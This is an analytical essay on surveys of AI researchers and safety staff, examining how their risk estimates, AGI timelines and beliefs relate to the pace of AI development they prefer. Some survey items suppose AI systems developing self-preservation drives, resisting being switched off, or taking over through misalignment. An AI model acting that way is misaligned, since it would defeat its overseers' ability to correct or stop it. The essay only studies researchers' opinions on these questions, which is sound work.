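Respondents in 2023 chose which pace of global AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents therefore preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

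Respondents agreed far more about safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Only 35% preferred slower progress, so at least half of those who wanted a higher priority for safety research did not also want a slowdown. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence of support for one.

The questions based on Stuart Russell's argument come closest to measuring both how hard researchers think alignment is and whether they want more work on it. More than half of respondents (57%) thought the problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Researchers might give all three answers because they expect AGI to be far away, because they agree with Bostrom that safety research will progress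 fastest once researchers can study real AGI, or for other reasons. So believing that alignment is hard doesn't automatically lead people to want more work on it now.

### Criticisms of the wording and the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. The article connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Critics of the movement argue that speculative scenarios distract from the discrimination and loss of privacy that AI already causes. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the survey.

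Grace and colleagues tried several wordings, partly to see how much the wording mattered, and got broadly similar answers. But every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them could not show whether the word itself made a catastrophe seem more likely and raised all the estimates. They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which members of the public gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such large swings, but they did not test this in their survey.

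They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If inexperience with small probabilities were inflating the estimates, we would expect these respondents to give lower ones. But people who already believe AI is dangerous have more reason to think about the risk, so this doesn't show that careful thought raises estimates.

The wording of the question matters less for the correlation between beliefs and policy preferences than for the average risk estimate. It would change the correlation only if it distorted some people's estimates more than others', for example by raising the estimates of people who had never considered the question but not those of people with firm opinions.

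The sample may also be biased, since 85% of the people the organisers reached did not take part. Alarmed researchers might have been more likely to reply, or sceptics might have looked at the questions and left. The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress, but they also linked to earlier waves of the survey, so recipients could easily find out more.

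They also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Most characteristics they checked were not significantly related to beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how it would turn out, so adjusting for these differences would probably change the average beliefs little. It could change average policy views more if industry researchers stand to lose more from a slowdown.

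Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is the organisers' best evidence that such people didn't skew the results much by replying more often. As a rough calculation, suppose they gave extremely bad outcomes an average chance of 18%, twice the overall average, and were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Correcting for this would lower the overall average only from 9% to about 8.5%. But some sceptics may have declined because they thought the questions silly, and this evidence can't rule that out. If they would have given low risk estimates and wanted fast progress, the survey understates the link between people's risk estimates and how fast they want AI to progress.

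### Two smaller surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there is a way to fully control such systems.

A researcher who doubts that scaling will lead to AGI might still expect a new method to succeed soon, so the two answers don't show that researchers oppose a halt because they think AGI is far away. The question also described a very demanding halt, one that would last until control is complete. Someone who opposes that might still support a two-year pause, or a halt until developers could show that the risk was low.

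In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences. About 5% of the target population of 6,323 took part. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while 64% disagreed.

This 36% is close to the 38% in the 2023 survey who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but the similarity means little. Whether respondents agree depends on both their risk estimate and what they count as plausible. One person may call a 1% chance of catastrophe plausible, while another may reserve the word for 20%. The statement also covers wars and accidents that kill hundreds of millions of people without threatening the species, and it leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. People who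 call risks plausible more readily may also support precautions more readily, in which case a correlation between this answer and support for regulation would partly measure caution rather than a belief about AI.

### What two percentages can show

Although two headline percentages can't reveal a correlation, they do limit what it could be. If a share a of respondents gave one answer and a share b gave another, the overlap can't be larger than the smaller share. It also can't be smaller than a + b − 100%, or than zero if that sum is negative. For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is:

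r = (overlap − a × b) / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

In the 2025 survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI and 70% opposed a halt, so between 46% and 70% did both. If the overlap was 46%, everyone who did not doubt scaling opposed a halt, and if it was 70%, none of those respondents opposed one. The table applies the same calculation to two pairs of answers from the 2023 survey.

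| Belief | Preference | Possible overlap | Possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling unlikely to produce AGI (76%) | Opposes a halt to AGI research (70%) | 46% to 70% | −0.37 to 0.86 |
| At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes (58%) | Prefers slower progress (35%) | 0% to 35% | −0.86 to 0.62 |
| At least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes (38%) | Wants more priority for safety research (70%) | 8% to 38% | −0.84 to 0.51 |

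These ranges are so wide that the percentages can't show whether the links are positive or negative. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which could move each percentage by a few points.

The limits still show that some researchers who see at least a 5% chance of extinction-level outcomes do not prefer slower progress. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance, but only 35% preferred slower progress. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have given 5% or more without preferring slower progress, which is about 40% of everyone who gave such an estimate. Some may have wanted to slow down only at a higher risk, and others may have expected the danger to come much later than the five years the question covered.

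At least 32% of respondents wanted to give safety research a higher priority while putting the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%, so fear of catastrophe is not the only source of support for such research.

### What the published data could show

Grace and colleagues report only the share of respondents who chose each answer to the question on preferred pace. They have published the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire, so other researchers can calculate correlations themselves.

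This is possible for preferred pace because every respondent received the question about long-run effects, so anyone who answered the question on preferred pace should also have a risk estimate in the data. About 650 people received the rarer extinction questions. If that many answered both the pace and long-run effects questions, and the correlation were 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.37, which would be precise enough to tell a weak link from a moderate one.

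An analyst should calculate the correlation for timeline answers separately for respondents given fixed years and those given fixed probabilities, because the two groups' answers implied such different dates. The analyst should also separate the questions about tasks from those about occupations, for the same reason.

Analysts should also examine timelines and risk estimates together. If researchers' policy views follow from their beliefs, a high risk estimate should go with a preference for slower progress mainly among people who expect AGI soon. People who expect it next century have less reason to care how fast AI progresses in the next five years. An analyst could test this by checking whether risk estimates correlate more strongly with preferred pace among respondents with short timelines than among those with long ones.

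Respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher risk estimates, so the analyst should check whether the link between risk estimates and preferred pace remains among people who had given the subject the same amount of thought. If it disappears, interest in AI risk, or the reading and social contacts that come with it, probably influences both answers.

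## Surveys that link researchers' beliefs to how fast they want AI built

Grace and colleagues published data that could link researchers' risk estimates to the pace they prefer, but did not report the link. Two other surveys report links between a belief about AI and a preferred pace. Field asked a small sample about nine beliefs and about when people should build AGI. A team at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 researchers whether AGI is inevitable and whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible. Neither survey collected numerical risk estimates, so neither can directly test whether these estimates explain 6% to 25% of the variance in policy views, as the simple model of a pause suggested.

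### What Field asked

Field's nine statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held in 2022 with 97 AI researchers about the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the objections, and turned the nine most common into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements are therefore mostly about whether AI is dangerous and worth worrying about. None covers the benefits of AI, the behaviour of rivals or the chance that a slowdown would work, any of which could change the pace a person prefers.

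Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Asked when "we" should build it, 7% of respondents said never, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 28% said soon but not as fast as possible. The other 23% wanted to develop "more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible".

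The answers partly depend on when respondents think AGI will become possible. "Eventually, but not soon" is a cautious answer from someone who thinks companies could build AGI in three years. Someone who thinks it is 60 years away could choose the same answer without wanting anyone to slow down.

### How closely beliefs and preferred timing were related

Field's paper reports two of the nine correlations between a belief and preferred AGI timing, and directs readers to an online repository for the others. A positive correlation means that people who agreed with the statement tended to want AGI sooner.

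| Statement | r | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.30 | 0.8% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare we should care about | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.18 | 0.2% |

The intervals assume 82 respondents instead of 111. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and the significance tests printed beside the two correlations imply that about 82 answered both questions.

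The first statement is the closest Field came to asking about timelines, and responses to it explain less than 1% of the variance in preferred timing. But it is a poor measure because it combines a forecast with an opinion about what deserves worry. Even a good measure might show little correlation, since expecting AI soon can be a reason either to hurry or to slow down.

Field describes the link between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of AI risk as one of the strongest in the data. Field's diagram of the strongest links joins two answers only if they correlate at 0.25 or more, so any belief it joins to preferred timing would explain at least 6% of the variance in that answer in this sample. For a correlation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.42 with 111 respondents and from 0.03 to 0.44 with 82, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing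 to about 20%.

Selecting the strongest correlations from a small sample also tends to exaggerate them. If each of the seven other statements had a true correlation of 0.15 with preferred timing, and their sampling errors were independent, the largest of the seven measured correlations would average about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 explains four times as much variance as one of 0.15.

People who wanted AGI soon and those who would never build it differed most clearly on whether humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Agreement averaged 3.4 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, but the second group had only about six people, so its average could easily be off by a full point.

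It is possible to estimate roughly what correlation these averages imply. Across the whole sample, agreement averaged 2.76 with a standard deviation of 1.32. If the people who answered the timing question were typical, the two remaining groups must together have averaged about 2.6. The correlation then depends on how those two groups differed:

| Average among those wanting AGI as fast as possible | Average among those wanting it eventually | r | R² |
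|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 20% |

Field reports that people at the two ends of the timing scale had clearly different technical beliefs, so the lower rows are more likely to be correct than the first. Even in the last row, beliefs about the off switch explain only a fifth of the variation in preferred timing.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

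Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want more precaution. They also know more about AI safety research than the first group and are more likely to do it for a living.

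Field's description of the first worldview includes a preference for building AGI soon, so it would be circular to say that the worldview explains the preference.

The correlations also don't show that experts divide into two camps. The same beliefs would correlate if researchers were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed. The standard deviations of the answers give a rough check. A statement's standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if answers fell evenly across the five options. For the five statements that define the two worldviews, the standard deviations run from 1.03 to 1.32. This rules out two large camps at opposite extremes, but not milder ones, such as half the sample answering 2 and half answering 4.

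Some respondents' written comments fit neither worldview. One thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, not AI destroying humanity. Such a person might agree that people can always turn AI off but still want slower development. Another respondent complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy countries overtook it. That is a reason to build AI faster whether or not it is controllable.

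### The influence of seven safety researchers

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of a correlation across the whole sample. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, in which Field also took part.

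These seven safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Being a safety researcher therefore correlates at about −0.4 with agreement. According to Field, most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". If all seven chose that answer, the difference between them and everyone else would contribute about 0.09 to the overall correlation between this statement and preferred timing.

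The seven people could account for much of the overall correlation if it was weak, but not if it was strong. If it was 0.25, removing them would reduce it to about 0.18, and the variance explained would fall from 6% to 3%. If it was 0.45, removing them would reduce it only to about 0.41. Field published averages for each profession but not the correlations within each one.

### Statements that mix beliefs with judgments

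Several statements in Field's survey are not purely empirical. To decide whether people overstate catastrophic risks, a respondent has to estimate the risk and judge what others say about it. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could disagree because one has read predictions of certain doom and the other has heard colleagues dismiss the subject.

Some respondents who thought the risks were overstated did not consider them negligible. In the sample, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. The second statement is about what researchers should do, so a correlation between it and preferred timing would link two preferences.

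Respondents who wanted speed didn't necessarily see safety work as an obstacle either. Among industry respondents, 36% wanted development as fast as possible, but the group as a whole disagreed more than academics or safety researchers with the claim that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Their average was 1.86, against 2.29 for academics and 2.14 for safety researchers. There were only about 14 industry respondents, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

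The best evidence about factual beliefs comes from the statements on the off switch, self-preservation drives, whether future AIs will have goals, and whether existing methods can produce AGI. Observing advanced AI systems could in principle settle each of these. If agreement with these statements correlated with preferred timing as strongly as agreement with the more evaluative ones, that would support the idea that researchers disagree about policy because they disagree about facts. If only the evaluative statements showed this correlation, it might mostly reflect a general attitude to AI safety.

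### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence. The table shows how familiarity correlated with five of the beliefs.

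| Belief | Alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| We can always turn AIs off | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Researchers should be concerned | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

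The strongest of these correlations explains 9% of the variance, and only six of the 15 would pass the usual significance test with 111 respondents. Some differences are still noticeable. For example, 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. If so, teaching them about it should make them more worried. But worry could also lead people to read the research. In Field's experiment, reading short passages about AI changed respondents' beliefs only slightly, though this is a weak test of what years of reading might do.

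The seven safety researchers could again explain part of the pattern. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and everyone else averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The gap between the two groups would by itself create a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks, which is nearly all of the −0.23 in the table. For the statement about turning AI off, the gap would create about −0.18 of the −0.30, so something else would have to explain the rest.

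Two results in the table count against the simple explanation that learning the arguments changes researchers' minds. Instrumental convergence includes the claim that advanced AIs will tend to preserve themselves, but knowing the term explained only about 3% of the variance in whether respondents believed this would happen. Familiarity with all three terms was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned. Even if learning about safety research changes researchers' technical beliefs, it may have little effect on what they think the profession should do.

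### Belief in AGI and support for speed

The UCL survey is much larger than Field's but covers fewer beliefs about advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Respondents took the survey before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

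O'Donovan and colleagues write that researchers who see AGI as inevitable are "much more likely" to want the fastest possible development, and that the difference is statistically significant. They compare the groups in a chart but do not report a correlation. Even a small difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so the table shows what gaps of different sizes would mean. It divides researchers into those who think AGI is inevitable (51%) and everyone else, and keeps overall support for the fastest possible development at 29%.

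| How much more likely believers are to want speed | Support among believers | Support among others | r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 30% | 28% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 times | 35% | 23% | 0.13 | 2% |
| Twice | 38% | 19% | 0.21 | 4% |
| Three times | 43% | 14% | 0.32 | 10% |

The difference in the first row would just reach statistical significance, but it is too small to call "much more likely". If that phrase means two or three times as likely, belief in AGI explains about 4% to 10% of the variance in support for fast development. Using all five answers to each question, instead of reducing them to yes or no, would probably give a somewhat higher figure.

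At least 43% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable did not support building AI as quickly as possible, however strong the link between the two views. Even if everyone who wanted the fastest possible development also thought AGI was inevitable, they would make up only 29 of every 51 researchers who thought so.

Most respondents to the same survey who opposed developing AI as fast as possible did not think its risks outweigh its benefits. Overall, 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal and only 9% said the risks are greater. Even if all of that 9% opposed the fastest possible development, another 31% of respondents also opposed it, and they make up more than three-quarters of its opponents.

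### Why believers in AGI might want speed

Enthusiasm about AI is one likely reason for this link. Tech Brew reports that believers in AGI were more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI. Researchers who expect AI to do great things may find it easier both to believe that AGI will come and to want it soon. Believing in AGI might make researchers want it sooner, or both views might come from general optimism about technology.

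Agreement that AGI is "inevitable" also partly measures whether a researcher thinks restraint would work. Someone who thinks companies could build AGI within five years, but that governments could stop them, should disagree. A researcher who doubts that restraint would work might prefer faster development even if they think the risk is fairly high.

Some of the researchers who reject both statements may think that current AI is overrated. In the UCL survey, 10% of those who don't think AGI is inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who do. A researcher who thinks companies are rushing out unreliable products has a good reason, unrelated to superintelligence, to oppose developing AI as fast as possible. Opposition to speed may therefore come both from people who expect very powerful AI and fear it and from people who don't expect it.

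The question format could exaggerate the link. Respondents rated their agreement with "AGI is inevitable" and "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. These people would add to the correlation even if they held neither view firmly. A survey could reduce this problem by reversing one of the statements, for example by asking whether AI should be developed more slowly than it could be.

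The UCL team also gave no definition of AGI and no date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2200 could both call it inevitable, so the result can't show how timelines relate to preferred pace.

### Why so few named existential risk

The UCL team also asked researchers an open-ended question about what worries them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues classified 3.4% of the answers as existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the 3,718 answers by hand after the team had tried automated methods. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

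The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided up the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, and adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%. The true combined share is probably somewhat lower, because some answers belong to more than one category and all the categories together add up to about 137%. Even so, the share of researchers who worry most about losing control of advanced AI could reasonably be put at twice the 3.4% figure.

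A main worry is also different from a risk estimate. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 95% chance that it spreads misinformation. She might name misinformation as her main worry because it is nearly certain and already happening. The UCL result therefore fits with the fairly high risk estimates that many researchers gave Grace and colleagues in 2023. Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about existential risk. It shows that extinction is rarely researchers' main worry, but not how likely they think it is.

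Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were about five times as likely as those who do not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). But the correlation between the two answers is only about 0.1, so belief in AGI explains about 1% of the variance in who named these risks.

### How belief in AGI can go with both speed and fear

In the UCL survey, the researchers who think AGI inevitable were more likely to want speed and also more likely to worry about existential risk. These findings are compatible because different believers can account for each. A researcher must expect AGI before fearing that it will escape human control, but must also expect it before hoping that it will cure diseases. An invented sample of 200 researchers shows how this might work:

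| | Worried about catastrophe | Not worried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AGI inevitable | 2 of 20 want speed | 36 of 80 want speed | 38 of 100 want speed |
| Do not think so | 0 of 5 want speed | 19 of 95 want speed | 19 of 100 want speed |

Believers in this sample are four times as likely as non-believers to be worried and twice as likely to want speed. In both rows, worried researchers want less speed than unworried ones. Believers want more speed overall because most of them aren't worried, and unworried believers are the keenest group. The effect of making researchers take AGI more seriously would depend on whether the new believers also became worried, so the right-hand column alone isn't enough to conclude that it would increase support for racing ahead.

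The link between belief in AGI and support for speed can reverse if more believers are worried. If 80 of the 100 believers were worried, and support for speed depended on belief and worry as before, 8 of the worried believers and 9 of the other 20 would want speed. That makes 17 of the 100 believers, slightly fewer than among the non-believers.

Worry was common among the safety researchers Field surveyed. They averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry respondents. They also disagreed most strongly that AGI is too far away to worry about. Yet most of them wanted to build it "eventually, but not soon". Seven respondents are too few to show how safety researchers in general think, but their answers fit a pattern in which expecting AGI leads to caution among people who also think it dangerous.

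The link the UCL team found may also have changed since 2024. In Sandle's 2026 report, a majority favored slowing or stopping development, which might suggest that researchers who expect AGI have become more worried about it. If so, belief in AGI may now predict support for fast development only weakly, or may even predict support for slowing down.

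## Surveys of AI safety staff and AI company employees

Field's sample included only seven safety researchers, too few to show how beliefs and policy preferences are related among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed a larger group, made up of people who were about to attend. The Summit is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and other work on existential risk. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

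Respondents gave a probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people.

| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
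| Risk estimate | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between AGI year and risk estimate was −0.25, which explains about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent. Judging by the spread of the answers, risk estimates were about 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for each year sooner that respondents expected AGI.

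This correlation is between two beliefs, so it doesn't show how either relates to policy views. But the beliefs are so weakly correlated in this group that a large enough survey could separate their effects on support for a pause.

The risk question combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, which respondents saw very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Someone who gave the same total probability but attributed nearly all of it to extinction would have a stronger reason to want a pause.

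### Timelines and funding priorities

The organisers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Attendees gave the highest average rating, +0.78, to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. For that problem, 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more". Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

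Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers reported no other link between a belief and a preference, and they did not give the size of this one. For illustration, if 25 respondents expected AGI by 2032 and averaged +0.2, and the other 34 averaged −0.4, the overall average would be close to the actual −0.14. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between expecting AGI by 2032 and favouring more resources would be about 0.3 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.52), and timelines would explain 9% of the variance in scores.

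These scores reflect one community's funding priorities, not its views on public policy. The organisers did not ask whether governments should pause or regulate AI. One respondent wanted to list a slowdown or pause as a separate category and give it "much more".

A low score for misaligned AI also doesn't mean the respondent thinks the problem is minor. One respondent said they scored problems mainly by how neglected they were, so they might have given a low score to a serious problem that already gets plenty of money. A critic of the survey guessed that some attendees asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and matched each increase with a cut. If so, two people with the same beliefs could give opposite scores.

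In a separate question, respondents chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it. However, respondents who want to fund more advocacy may disagree about what the advocates should demand.

### Who attended the Summit

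The same critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas that the critic thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos promoting work on human takeover before polling the people who read them, and the critic called the result an echo chamber.

One of the organisers accepted that attendees shared many assumptions and considered this fair for an event about existential risk. But he or she thought the critic exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any. The organiser mainly concluded from the results that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

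The critic's two complaints affect correlations differently. If everyone read the same memo and became slightly keener on preventing human takeover, the average score would rise but its correlation with timelines would stay the same. Choosing whom to invite based on their views can change a correlation even if every answer is sincere.

### Restriction of range

Correlations between risk estimates and policy views are usually weaker among people chosen for their high concern. Statisticians call this restriction of range. In the invented example below, two researchers at each level of estimated risk rate their support for a pause from 0 to 10.

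| Risk estimate | Support for a pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 and 5 |
| 20% | 2 and 6 |
| 30% | 3 and 7 |
| 40% | 4 and 8 |
| 50% | 5 and 9 |

Across all ten researchers, the correlation is 0.58, and risk estimates explain 33% of the variance in support. If a safety organisation hired only the four researchers who put the risk at 40% or more, the correlation among them would be 0.24, and risk estimates would explain only 6% of the variance. An extra ten percentage points of risk would still go with one extra point of support. The correlation would be lower because the four differ by at most ten percentage points in their risk estimates, while their other reasons for supporting or opposing a pause vary as much as they do among all ten.

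The Summit attendees' risk estimates were spread out, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, but nobody gave less than 5%. By contrast, at least half of the researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or less.

The missing low estimates matter if support depends on the ratio between a person's risk estimate and their risk threshold, as in the simple model of a pause. On a logarithmic scale, which reflects these ratios, 0.1% and 5% are much further apart than 50% and 95%. Suppose that, on this scale, thresholds have twice the standard deviation of risk estimates across the profession. Risk estimates would then explain 20% of the variance in support. Among safety staff whose risk estimates have half the usual spread but whose thresholds vary as much as the profession's, risk estimates would explain only about 6%.

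The attendees' timelines also covered a limited range, with none giving an AGI year later than 2045. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2047, though for a somewhat more demanding milestone. People who expect AGI next century have less reason to work on AI safety, so few of them would be at such a meeting. The correlation of −0.25 may therefore understate how closely timelines and risk estimates are related across the profession.

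Selection can even reverse a correlation. Suppose an organisation hires people who either think the risk is high or feel strongly that governments should restrain AI companies. Employees with low risk estimates will mostly hold strong policy views, because otherwise they would not have been hired. Higher risk estimates could then go with weaker support for restraint among the staff, even if they go with stronger support across the profession.

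### Alignment researchers in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe a survey of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself and launched the survey in spring 2024. AE Studio's longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also covers about 250 members of the effective altruism movement.

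According to an open letter from AE Studio, more than 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and fewer than one in ten thought that today's methods would solve alignment before AGI arrives. AE Studio's staff write that support for a pause "naturally pairs" with this pessimism.

The two figures, rounded to 60% and 10%, are consistent with any correlation between pessimism and support for a pause from −0.27 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, pessimism would explain only 17% of the variance in support. This is another case of restricted range, since nearly everyone gave the same answer about alignment. Pessimism might be the main reason alignment researchers as a group support a pause, yet do little to explain why some of them don't.

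AE Studio did analyse individual answers, but it used personality and moral values to predict each researcher's views. Its model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The most useful predictor of researchers' views on a pause was how much they valued liberty, which in this questionnaire includes individual freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth.

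A predictor's importance in a random forest does not show the direction of the link or how much of the variation it explains, so the result cannot confirm the expectation that people who value liberty would oppose a pause. It also does not show that values matter more than beliefs, because the team did not use beliefs about alignment or timelines as predictors.

The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers can calculate the missing correlations. Respondents rated whether alignment research was on track, whether they expected AGI within five years, and whether they supported a pause. If either belief correlated with support for a pause at 0.3, the confidence interval for 125 respondents would run from about 0.13 to 0.45.

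One person who abandoned the survey partway through found it long and suspected that the people who finished it were junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because most respondents did not expect AGI within five years (by 2029), and many may have changed their minds since.

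### AI governance specialists in 2022

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is better designed for linking beliefs with preferences. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent questions to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 Expert Survey. The think tank invited each person to give a risk estimate, say when they expected transformative AI, and rate how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals in AI governance.

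The organisation announced the survey in 2023 but put all the results in a separate online folder, with a policy on how readers may share them. The announcement therefore adds no public evidence on how beliefs correlate with policy support.

Correlating the two beliefs with the 53 goals would give 106 pairs, about five of which would pass the usual significance test by chance even if no real links existed. The ratings, like those from the Summit, measure funding priorities. They also predate ChatGPT, and one of the people behind the survey later wrote that some of its omissions looked odd given newer policy opportunities.

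### Interviews with company and academic researchers

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The 25 included seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in universities. The interviews were mainly about whether AI that does AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor more quickly than the last did, until progress no longer needs people.

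Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because even people can't identify such ideas in advance.

Groups this small can differ by chance. For example, if six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, a difference at least that large would arise by chance alone about 15% of the time.

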